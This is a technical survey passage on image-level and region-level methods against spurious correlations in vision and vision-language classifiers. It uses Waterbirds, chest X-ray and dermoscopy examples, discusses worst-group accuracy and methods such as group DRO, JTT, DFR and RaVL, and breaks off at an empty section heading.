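# Region-level and image-level methods against spurious correlations in vision models

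## Spurious cues, groups and worst-group accuracy

An image classifier trained on labelled examples can lower its training error by using anything in a picture that predicts the label. For ducks, this could be the bill or the water that appears in most photographs of them. A *core feature*, such as the bill, makes an image belong to its class. A *spurious cue*, such as the water, is correlated with the class in the training data but does not make an image belong to it. A classifier that relies on the water works well on new pictures that resemble the training data, but misclassifies a duck in a wood.

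Researchers have developed two broad kinds of remedy for spurious correlations. Image-level methods work on whole images, for instance by giving some of them more weight in training. Region-level methods first separate the parts of an image, such as a bird and its background, and then change how the model treats each part. Comparing the two kinds requires a dataset in which the spurious cue is known and a measure of the harm it does.

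### The Waterbirds dataset

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built such a dataset, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They took bird photographs that came with masks marking which pixels belong to the bird, cut the birds out, and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl form the class "waterbird", and all other species form the class "landbird". In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear against the matching background and 5% against the other.

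A *group* is the set of all images that share a class and a value of the spurious cue. Two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on inferring groups from heatmaps, lists their sizes for each part of the data.

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
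| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| All | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the *minority groups*. They break the correlation and are rare in the training data. Some experiments exclude them from training entirely.

A classifier that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. The other 240 images include every waterbird on land, so its accuracy on that group is 0%. The 95% alone would not distinguish it from a classifier that recognises birds and makes a few scattered mistakes.

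Standard training (ERM, for empirical risk minimisation) gives a network little reason to avoid this solution. It looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over all $n$ training examples, with no regard to groups:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The minority groups supply 5% of the terms in that sum. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, this way. After one pass through the data, it scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on its worst group, close to the background-only classifier. After 300 passes, it labelled every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but on test images it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. The network had fitted the exceptions in its training set but had not learned the birds well enough to handle new exceptions.

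### Average and worst-group accuracy

For a classifier $f$ and a group $g$ with $n_g$ test images, the group's accuracy is the share of those images that $f$ labels correctly:

$$\text{Acc}_g(f) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

*Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest of these values, and average accuracy is a weighted sum of them:

$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_g \text{Acc}_g(f), \qquad \text{Avg}(f) = \sum_g w_g\,\text{Acc}_g(f), \qquad \sum_g w_g = 1$$

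The problem is the choice of weights $w_g$. If they are the groups' shares of the test set, the average is the fraction of test images that the model gets right. Sagawa and colleagues instead used the groups' shares of the training set. They had split each class evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets, because otherwise there would have been too few minority images to measure accuracy on those groups, and the training weights restore the original proportions. The background-only classifier averages 95% on the test set with the training weights, but only 50% when every test image counts equally.

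The difference stays large for less extreme models. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 99% of landbirds on land, 80% of landbirds on water, 60% of waterbirds on land and 95% of waterbirds on water. Its average accuracy is 96.9% when the groups are weighted by their share of the training set and 86.8% when they are weighted by their share of the test set.

Both conventions are in use. *DRoP* (2024), a paper on discarding training data, plots Waterbirds results under each. Roder and Schweighofer (2026) use the plain count in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, arguing that training weights do not suit experiments whose training and test groups differ. With training weights, a group with no training images would get a weight of zero, so the model's errors on it would not affect the average. Their ResNet-50 with standard training averaged 93.6%,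 below the 97.3% of Sagawa and colleagues, but its worst-group accuracy was higher, at 74.9% against 60.0%, so comparing the two averages would rank the networks in the wrong order.

Worst-group accuracy needs no weights, so it is safer to compare across papers. But the baseline figures still vary. Besides the 60.0% and 74.9% just mentioned, *ExMap* reports 76.8% for a ResNet-50 with standard training, so a new method's apparent gain depends a good deal on which baseline it is compared with. The measure is also based on only 642 test images. At an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a lead of one or two points between papers may be due to chance. The balanced validation set also makes it easier to tune methods on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues expected tuning for the worst group to be harder and noisier when the validation data are as skewed as the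 training data, as they usually would be in practice.

### Embeddings and zero-shot classification

Many corrections act on the *embedding*, the vector $h = \phi(x)$ into which an image encoder $\phi$ turns an image $x$, rather than on the pixels. An ordinary classifier puts one linear layer on top of the encoder and computes $\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$, a probability for each class. The encoder and this final layer can fail separately. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) starts from earlier findings that an embedding may contain information about both the bird and the background even when the final layer decides mainly by the background. In that case, repairing the final layer may be enough.

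A *vision-language model* (VLM) has a second encoder, for text, and places images and texts in one embedding space. The best-known model of this type is CLIP, which *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced. CLIP learns from images with captions. For a batch of $N$ pairs with image embeddings $u_j$ and text embeddings $v_j$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\langle u_j, v_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\langle u_j, v_k\rangle/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{\langle u_j, v_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\langle u_k, v_j\rangle/\tau}}\right]$$

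where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the inner product and $\tau$ a temperature that the model learns. The first term is small when an image lies closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and the second when a caption lies closer to its own image than to the other images. Losses of this kind are called contrastive.

Such a model can classify without any training on the task. The user writes a short text $t_y$ for each class, such as "A photo of a waterbird", and the model picks the class whose text embedding $\psi(t_y)$ has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding:

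$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \frac{\langle \phi(x), \psi(t_y)\rangle}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert\psi(t_y)\rVert}$$

This is *zero-shot classification*. It avoids training on the skewed Waterbirds training set but does not make the model robust. In Roder and Schweighofer's tests, zero-shot CLIP correctly classified 60.0% of the Waterbirds test images and 31.5% of those in the worst group, though the unusual class names may partly explain the low accuracy.

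Further training on a small specialised dataset (fine-tuning) can add new spurious cues. *RAVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of animal pictures in which butterflies nearly always appear with flowers. A VLM fine-tuned on them may associate the look of a flower with the word "butterfly", and then miss butterflies without flowers and mistake other animals among flowers for butterflies. The single embedding of such a picture mixes the insect and the plant. With a *region embedding*, a vector that the same image encoder produces for one part of the image, one can measure how close the flower alone is to the text "butterfly".

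### Local cues in medical images

The correlation in Waterbirds is artificial, but similar ones arise in ordinary hospital care, and the cue often occupies a specific region of the image. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a network that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had one. The network's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Patients without a drain have not been treated, and a missed diagnosis can be fatal for them.

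CLIP-type models show the same pattern, but studies differ on its size. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them zero-shot. Five did better on cases with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a precision-recall measure. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, is weak evidence against the pattern because it detected pneumothorax no better than chance on the study's main dataset. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) trained linear classifiers on the image encoder of one of the six and found a much smaller gap, with an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This may be partly because the study also divided the patients without pneumothorax by drain, and a drain cannot help a classifier detect pneumothorax when every image contains one. The drain labels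 for patients without pneumothorax were also unreliable. Of five images that the researchers inspected, three were labelled "no drain" but contained one.

The cleanest evidence comes from dermatology, where researchers could photograph the same lesions with and without the cue. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested how the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin affected a melanoma detector approved as a medical device in Europe, using pictures of 130 moles and melanomas. The detector correctly classified 84.1% of the 107 benign moles as benign without ink and 45.8% with it, so false alarms rose from 17 to 58. Cropping the marked pictures by hand to the lesion raised the share to 97.2%, with 3 false alarms, which was better than the result for the unmarked pictures. Either something else in the surrounding skin had also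 misled the detector, or the closer view of the lesion helped.

Such markings remain in the data used to train new models. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) describes ink and measuring rulers in ISIC 2019, a standard training set of 25,331 skin lesion images. *CAMEO* (2026) explains that the rulers are informative because clinicians measure the lesions that worry them.

### What each kind of method takes as its unit

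Cropping the ink away is the simplest form of region-level correction, since it changes one part of the picture and leaves the lesion alone. An *image-level method* acts on the whole image, through its weight in training, its group label or its single embedding. Group reweighting, for example, minimises a sum $\sum_i w_i\,\ell(f(x_i), y_i)$ in which images from minority groups have larger weights $w_i$. Each image has one weight, which applies to both the bird and the forest behind it. The method of Yazdan Parast and colleagues is also image-level, although it uses no group labels. It adjusts the embeddings of whole training images so that a final layer trained on them does better on hard validation images.

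A *region-level method* treats parts of one image differently, by boxes, patches or masks. With a mask $m$ that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, Roder and Schweighofer write the two parts as

$$x_{\text{fg}} = x \odot m, \qquad x_{\text{bg}} = x \odot (1 - m)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Training can then replace the background, or penalise the model for using it, without touching the bird.

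Image-level and region-level methods have different requirements. Reweighting, an image-level method, can give 56 images of waterbirds on land more influence in training, but it needs at least some such images. A region-level method can work with only images of waterbirds on water, since each contains a bird and a background to separate. But it needs a way to find the boundary between them and identify which region contains the core feature. It is also less suited to cues that have no location, such as the noise of a particular X-ray scanner. Varma and colleagues argue that image-level correction may fail to make a model ignore a cue because it never intervenes on the feature itself.

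Some methods combine the two units. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, look for cues with an object detector, which finds separate things in each picture. For each detected attribute $s$ they compute how much the model's accuracy on a class depends on its presence:

$$\delta(\mathcal{D}, s) = \text{acc}(\mathcal{D} \mid s = 1) - \text{acc}(\mathcal{D} \mid s = 0)$$

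A large gap may indicate a spurious cue, like the babies that accompany pacifiers in ImageNet, or a legitimate attribute on which the model relies too heavily, like the yellow of taxis, so a person has to judge which it is. The correction then acts on the embeddings of whole images and their texts. *ExMap* similarly computes heatmaps of the pixels that drove each prediction, clusters them, and uses the clusters as group labels for retraining on whole images. On Waterbirds, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.5%, about the same as the 92.1% from the same retraining with true group labels for the validation set.

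## How image-level methods correct a model

In standard training on Waterbirds, the minority groups account for only 5% of the loss. The image-level methods developed between 2019 and 2023 either raise that share or correct the model after training, by refitting its last layer or editing its embeddings. Newer papers mostly use these methods as baselines, though the newer methods work on much the same principles.

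### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds partly to test group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). It requires a group label for every training image and replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \max_{g} \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Each group's loss is an average over its own $n_g$ images, so the 56 waterbirds on land can matter as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land. Finding the exact maximum would take a pass through the whole dataset before every training step. The algorithm therefore keeps a running weight $q_g$ for each group, and the weights sum to 1. After drawing an example $(x, y)$ from group $g$, it makes two updates:

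$$q_g \leftarrow q_g\, e^{\eta_q \ell(\theta; x, y)} \ \text{(then rescale all weights to sum to 1)}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

Here $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ are step sizes. A high loss raises the group's weight, which makes the next steps on that group larger. This reweighting adds less than 5% to the running time.

The group DRO objective alone achieves little with a large network, which can fit every training image. All the group losses are then near zero, so the worst group's loss is close to the average. With ordinary settings, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.9%, against 60.0% for standard training. Sagawa and colleagues then multiplied the usual penalty on large parameter values by 10,000, which stopped the network from fitting everything. Worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% with group DRO. It fell to 21.3% with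 standard training, because when some errors are unavoidable, the average loss stays low if they fall on small groups.

Even then, accuracy on the smallest group dropped by 15.4 points between training and test images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a tuned constant. The term is about eight times larger for the 56 waterbirds on land than for the 3,498 landbirds on land. It raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

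A simpler alternative is to draw each group with equal probability throughout training. In a wider search over settings, this reached 88.0% and group DRO 91.4%, a difference of about two standard errors. Because the group weights are fixed, training cannot put more weight on a group that is harder to fit. On a text dataset, fixed weights did slightly worse than standard training. Sagawa and colleagues also construct a problem with two examples in which the best possible worst-case loss is 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

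### Guessing the groups from errors

Group labels for a whole training set are expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, replaced them with the errors of a first model. Their method, JTT, trains a standard network for a limited number of passes through the data and collects the set $E$ of training images that it misclassifies. A second network then minimises

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i), \qquad w_i = \begin{cases}\lambda_{\text{up}} & \text{if image } i \text{ is in } E\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

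where $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ sets the extra weight on the errors. The length of the first stage matters, because a network that trains for too long fits the minority images too and leaves $E$ empty. On Waterbirds, between 40 and 60 passes worked well. Worst-group accuracy was 86.7%, up from 72.6% with standard training.

The guesses behind this result are rough. The error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of it. Going by the paper's figures for each group, more than half of the set were waterbirds on water, a majority group. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because waterbirds of any kind are only 23% of the training images. The extra images are useful, since worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7% without them. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group changed the result by only 0.7 points. JTT therefore seems to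 work as an approximate reweighting of groups and classes, and it matters little which particular images the first model got wrong.

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, derive when errors are a good guide. Let $\rho$ be the share of images in which the cue agrees with the class, and suppose that the first model's prediction follows the cue except with probability $\epsilon$. By Bayes' rule,

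$$P(\text{minority} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, 72% of the errors come from minority groups. The share falls to 50% with $\epsilon = 0.05$ and to 5% with $\epsilon = 0.5$, which is no better than drawing images at random. So the first model's errors can be used to find the minority groups only if the model relies heavily on the cue. In JTT's error set, about 46% of the images came from minority groups.

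Garg and colleagues use this signal to build a tree-shaped classifier. Training images that the model classifies correctly go to an "easy" branch of their class, and the rest go to a "hard" branch. Each branch has its own small classifier. The hard branches captured 82.2% of landbirds on water and 74.4% of waterbirds on land. On skin lesion images, where coloured patches often accompany benign lesions, the hard branch captured only 47.3% of the benign lesions without a patch.

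### Retraining only the last layer

The strongest case for image-level correction is that the encoder may need no correction at all. Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) showed this with deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, describe and extend. DFR trains a network in the standard way and freezes its encoder $\phi$. It then fits a new final layer on a held-out set $B$ that contains equally many images from each group:

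$$\min_{W, b} \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{i \in B} \ell(W\phi(x_i) + b,\; y_i)$$

This can work if the embedding describes both the bird and the background, for example with one number for each. In the original training data, the background agrees with the class 95% of the time, so the final layer gives the background number a large weight. In $B$, half of each class appears on each background, so the background no longer helps predict the class and the new layer has to use the number for the bird. If the embedding contained no information about the bird, no final layer could do well on all four groups, so DFR's high worst-group accuracy is evidence that standard training learns the core feature.

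The method needs few images. The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images each, so a subset balanced across the four groups has at most 532. That is enough because the method retrains only the last layer, which in a ResNet-50 with two classes has about 4,100 of the network's more than 23 million parameters.

Qiu and colleagues removed the need for group labels in the retraining step. Their method, automatic feature reweighting (AFR), trains the network on 80% of the training set and retrains the last layer on the other 20%. On Waterbirds, this second part would contain about 11 waterbirds on land. Each of its images has the weight

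$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i} e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j} e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}}$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the original network gives to the correct class, $\gamma$ sets how strongly poor predictions count, and $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of images in class $y$. The last layer, with parameters $\omega$ and original values $\hat\omega$, then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AFR}}(\omega) = \sum_i \mu_i\, \ell(x_i, y_i; \omega) + \lambda \lVert \omega - \hat\omega \rVert_2^2$$

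The second term keeps the new layer close to the old one, so that fitting the minority images does not worsen predictions on the others. With $\gamma = 4.4$, an image with $\hat p = 0.1$ has about 50 times the weight of an image from the same class with $\hat p = 0.99$. On Waterbirds, this setting gives the two minority groups 46% of the total weight. Unlike JTT, AFR does not need to stop the first stage early, because a fully trained network still makes errors on held-out minority images. Retraining takes less than a minute once the embeddings have been computed.

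Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, give further evidence that the embeddings contain what a robust classifier needs. They compute the average embedding of each class and treat an image as a minority example if it lies closer to another class's average than to its own. Let $U_k$ be the minority examples that this rule finds in class $k$, and $V_k$ the rest. The corrected centre of the class gives both sets equal weight, whatever their sizes:

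$$C_k = \frac{1}{2|U_k|}\sum_{u \in U_k} u + \frac{1}{2|V_k|}\sum_{v \in V_k} v$$

NSF learns to scale and shift each dimension of the embedding so that images move towards the centre of their class. This shrinks the dimensions that vary with the cue. Training a new classifier on the unchanged embeddings, with equal samples from the two sets, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 72.6% to 86.9%. Adding the learned transformation raised it to 91.4%.

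NSF also helped on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, but less completely. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.2% with standard training to 70.2% with NSF, and average accuracy fell from 89.8% to 81.9%. Group DRO, which uses group labels and trains the whole network, reached 74.5% on the worst group.

The accuracy a new last layer can reach depends on the encoder. HSFM, Yazdan Parast and colleagues' method of adjusting training embeddings to reduce errors on hard validation images, reached 93.1% on Waterbirds with a ResNet-50 first trained on that dataset. With a CLIP encoder that they did not fine-tune, it reached 80.5%, up from 68.4%. The two encoders also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Low accuracy after retraining does not prove that the embedding lacks the information needed to classify the images. On a dataset of 196 car models, DFR reached 32.8%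 and HSFM reached 85.1% with the same encoder, which had never been trained on the cars.

### Results in recent papers

The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in four papers from 2025 and 2026. The last row shows the method that each paper introduces.

| Method | Li and colleagues | Yazdan Parast and colleagues | Garg and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6% | 74.6% | 63.3% | 69.1% |
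| Simple resampling | – | – | – | 77.7% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% | – |
| AFR | 90.4% | – | – | – |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% | 78.6% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 92.3% | 92.1% | – |
| New method | 91.1% | 93.1% | 88.0% | 91.2% |

The fourth paper is by Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*. Their method, SCER, uses group labels to compute the average embedding of each group. Differences between backgrounds within a class give a spurious direction $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$, and differences between classes on the same background give a core direction $\Delta_{\text{core}}$. Training then minimises

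$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{worst}} + \lambda_{\text{spur}}\,\text{cor}(\beta, \Delta_{\text{spur}})\lVert\Delta_{\text{spur}}\rVert_\Sigma - \lambda_{\text{core}}\,\text{cor}(\beta, \Delta_{\text{core}})\lVert\Delta_{\text{core}}\rVert_\Sigma$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{worst}}$ is the worst-group loss, $\beta$ are the weights of the final layer, $\text{cor}$ measures how closely they align with a direction, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\Sigma$ is a length that takes account of the spread of the embeddings. The loss is lower when the classifier depends less on the background and more on the bird.

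The agreement between columns is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yazdan Parast and colleagues and Garg and colleagues quote the older methods' Waterbirds results from earlier papers. JTT's 86.7%, for example, is the figure Liu and colleagues first reported. Park and colleagues take their figures for standard training, resampling and group DRO from a benchmark study that ran many methods under one protocol. In that study, group DRO reached only 78.6%, almost 13 points below its usual figure. The new methods are at most about a point ahead of DFR, so the training and tuning procedure can matter more than which of the better methods is used.

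The same benchmark supports the view that simple balancing competes with more complex methods. Resampling came within a point of group DRO on Waterbirds. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which gender is a spurious cue for hair colour, resampling reached 87.4% and group DRO 89.0%. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites a related finding by Idrissi and colleagues that balancing only the classes, by discarding images from large ones or sampling all classes equally, can also improve group robustness. Class balancing needs no group labels. On Waterbirds it would raise the waterbirds' share of training images from 23% to 50%, although 95% of them would still be on water.

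### Editing embeddings with text

A vision-language model that classifies zero-shot has no trained last layer to refit. But its text encoder can turn a description of the cue, such as "water background", into a direction in the embedding space. If $v$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the simplest correction subtracts the part of the image embedding $h$ that lies along it:

$$h' = h - \langle h, v\rangle v$$

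The edit applies to the whole image's embedding. It may also remove evidence for the right class, since the text embeddings of "waterbird" and "water" probably overlap.

RoboShot (Adila and colleagues, 2024) asks a large language model for the core and spurious attributes of each task and uses the answers to adjust image embeddings. Lu, Chai and Wang object in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models* (2025) that the results of such methods depend on the generated prompts. TIE*, a version of their own method, uses the name of the spurious attribute to guess its value for each image, then uses that guess to correct the embedding.

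In *SAGE*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on five CLIP-type models and proposed an alternative that needs neither a language model nor the name of the cue. For each image and each prompt template, such as "a photo of a…", SAGE computes the gap between the highest and lowest class similarity. It then classifies the image with the templates that have the largest gaps. Worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds were as follows.

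| Model | Plain zero-shot | RoboShot | TIE* | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 41.0% | 27.6% | 34.1% | 41.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.5% | 39.3% | 55.8% | 46.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.6% | 48.1% | 39.1% | 47.8% |
| ALIGN | 50.0% | 38.3% | 42.2% | 47.0% |
| AltCLIP | 37.2% | 54.2% | 21.0% | 42.6% |
| Mean | 36.7% | 41.5% | 38.4% | 44.9% |

RoboShot made two of the five models worse than plain zero-shot classification, and TIE* made three worse. SAGE lowered the accuracy of one. Even the best result, 55.8%, is far below what retraining achieves, so these methods are mainly useful to someone who has no labelled images.

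### Fine-tuning with a detector and text

With labelled images, text can also guide fine-tuning. When Yang and colleagues ran their detector-based search for cues on ImageNet, CLIP's accuracy was 45.2 points lower for can openers without a can and 18.5 points lower for erasers without a hand. Once a person has judged an attribute to be spurious, fine-tuning separates it from the class by means of a contrastive loss. For an example $i$ with embedding $a_i$, let $P$ be the examples in the batch that should lie close to it and $Q$ those that should lie further away:

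$$\text{CS}(P, Q) = -\mathbb{E}_{i,\, p \in P}\left[\log\frac{e^{\langle a_i, a_p\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{p' \in P} e^{\langle a_i, a_{p'}\rangle/\tau} + \sum_{q \in Q} e^{\langle a_i, a_q\rangle/\tau}}\right]$$

The full loss is the ordinary CLIP loss plus four terms of this form, all with equal weight. The terms $\mathcal{L}_{vc}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{lc}$ concern the class, and $\mathcal{L}_{vs}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{ls}$ concern the cue.

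$\mathcal{L}_{vc}$ uses image embeddings, and $P$ contains images of the same class. $\mathcal{L}_{lc}$ does the same for texts. $\mathcal{L}_{vs}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{ls}$ also use images and texts, respectively, but $P$ contains only examples that share both the class and the value of the cue. $\mathcal{L}_{vc}$ therefore pulls together the embeddings of two waterbirds on different backgrounds, while $\mathcal{L}_{vs}$ pushes them apart. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues combined the two class terms with one of the two cue terms, and trained only the layers that project images and texts into the shared space. The detector draws a box around each attribute, but the loss uses only whether the attribute is present.

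On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 77.5% with CLIP's ResNet-50 and up to 90.5% with its larger vision transformer, compared with 54.4% and 58.1%, respectively, when training with the usual classification loss. Fine-tuning with the ordinary CLIP loss alone gave 77.1% and 89.7%, so the additional terms contributed less than one point. With the ResNet-50, the gain came with lower average accuracy, at most 84.7% compared with 93.5% for the usual classification loss.

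The additional terms had a clearer effect on which parts of the image the model used. Yang and colleagues scored how well heatmaps of the pixels behind each prediction matched a box around the bird. With the ResNet-50, the worst group's score rose from 0.128 after ordinary CLIP fine-tuning to 0.587 with the image version of the cue term. The score barely changed with the transformer.

### The need for group labels

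Critics often object that image-level methods need group labels or good guesses at them, and this is largely true even of methods that train without group labels. Liu and colleagues chose JTT's settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, lower than with standard training. Qiu and colleagues also tune AFR on validation group labels, although Li and colleagues list JTT and AFR as using no group labels.

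A small number of labels can be enough. JTT still reached 86.9% with a tenth of the validation set, about 120 images, but only 76.0% with a twentieth. The greater difficulty is that someone must know the cue before they can label it.

The newest methods reduce this dependence, but they still use the balanced validation set of the Waterbirds dataset. Li and colleagues learn NSF's transformation on this set, and Yazdan Parast and colleagues take their hard examples from it. Images of waterbirds on land make up 11% of the validation set but only 1.2% of the training set. A method can therefore benefit from the validation set's balance without using any group labels.

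Guessed groups would be more useful if people could recognise the cue in them. JTT's error set is unlikely to help with this, because a person looking through it would mostly see waterbirds on water. The tree of Garg and colleagues gives tidier groups, and its heatmaps show the hard waterbird branch responding to the bird and the easy one to the water. But they checked the branches against cues they already knew, so it is unclear whether someone unfamiliar with the data could name the cue. The detector of Yang and colleagues has the advantage of returning a word, such as "baby" or "hand", though only for things in its vocabulary.

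### Groups with no examples

Better labels cannot solve the problem of a group that is missing from the training data. If all images in group $g$ have the weight $w_g$, the reweighted loss is

$$\sum_i w_i\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) = \sum_g w_g\, n_g\, L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

When group $g$ is empty ($n_g = 0$), it contributes nothing to the sum, however large $w_g$ is. Weighting by inverse frequency would divide by zero. In group DRO, the average loss of an empty group is undefined, so the maximum can only cover the groups that are present.

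Giving each image its own weight does not help either. If the training set contains only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, a classifier that recognises birds and one that recognises backgrounds can both give the correct class the same probability on each training image. Every loss $\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$ is then the same for both classifiers, and so is every weighted sum of the losses. No choice of weights can favour the bird classifier, although the background classifier would misclassify every waterbird on land.

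The other methods have the same problem. JTT and AFR infer groups from errors, but the background classifier makes none. DFR cannot assemble a balanced set without the missing groups. SCER cannot compute its directions, because each class appears on only one background and each background has only one class. NSF leaves out any class in which it finds no minority examples.

This argument concerns only what a model can learn from the training data, and the model may still do fairly well on a missing group for other reasons, such as its pretraining. The argument also doesn't apply to text-based edits, which require a description of the cue rather than pictures of the missing group. And a few images from outside the training set can make a large difference to DFR. In the version of MetaShift that Yazdan Parast and colleagues use, the training images show cats on sofas and beds and dogs on benches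 and bikes, while the test images show both animals on shelves. Standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 64.1%, JTT reached 64.6%, and group DRO reached 66.0%. DFR, which retrained the model's last layer on validation data consisting of 81 images of animals on shelves, reached 72.8%.

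## Finding the regions that mislead a model

A list of misclassified images does little to reveal an unknown spurious cue, because each image contains many things that could have caused the error. Yang and colleagues narrow the search with an object detector, but this only finds cues that the detector has labels for.

RaVL (Varma et al.) searches image regions without needing region names or group labels. Its discovery stage ranks clusters of similar regions by how much they affect the accuracy of a fine-tuned VLM. A later training stage uses a region-aware loss to make the model rely less on misleading regions. Discovery requires a validation set with class labels. In the example of butterflies and flowers, these labels would name the animal in each picture but would not mark the flowers.

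### From images to clusters of regions

RaVL first divides every validation image into candidate regions. These can be equal parts, such as quadrants, or boxes from a region proposal network, which marks places likely to contain an object. The model under investigation then produces an embedding for each region using an operation called RoIAlign.

An image encoder turns a picture into a feature map, a coarse grid with a vector in each cell. *RegionCLIP* (2021), a paper on training CLIP with regions, explains that RoIAlign takes a region's features from the full image's map by interpolation. Interpolation is useful because the edges of the box around a region rarely line up with the edges of the cells. If each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, a box that starts at pixel 100 starts 3.125 cells into the map. An older operation rounded this to 3, which shifts the edge by 4 pixels. According to *Scene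 Understanding for Autonomous Manipulation with Deep Learning* (2019), RoIAlign avoids the rounding by dividing the box into a small grid, interpolating the map's values at four evenly spaced points in each part of the grid, and keeping the largest value in each part.

The encoder still has to turn the result into a single vector comparable with text embeddings. In *CORA* (2023), a paper on object detection with CLIP, the first three blocks of the encoder process the whole image. RoIAlign then crops the box from the resulting feature map, and the last block and the final pooling layer process only that crop. The region now has its own embedding, so the model can classify it zero-shot, as it would a whole image.

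RaVL clusters the region embeddings using K-Medoids with cosine distance. Each cluster forms around a medoid, a region that lies close to the others in the cluster. RaVL tests two to five times as many clusters as classes and keeps the number with the highest silhouette score. This score is high when regions lie much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. Using more clusters than classes makes it more likely that different features, such as flowers and leaves, end up in separate clusters.

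### Influence score and performance gap

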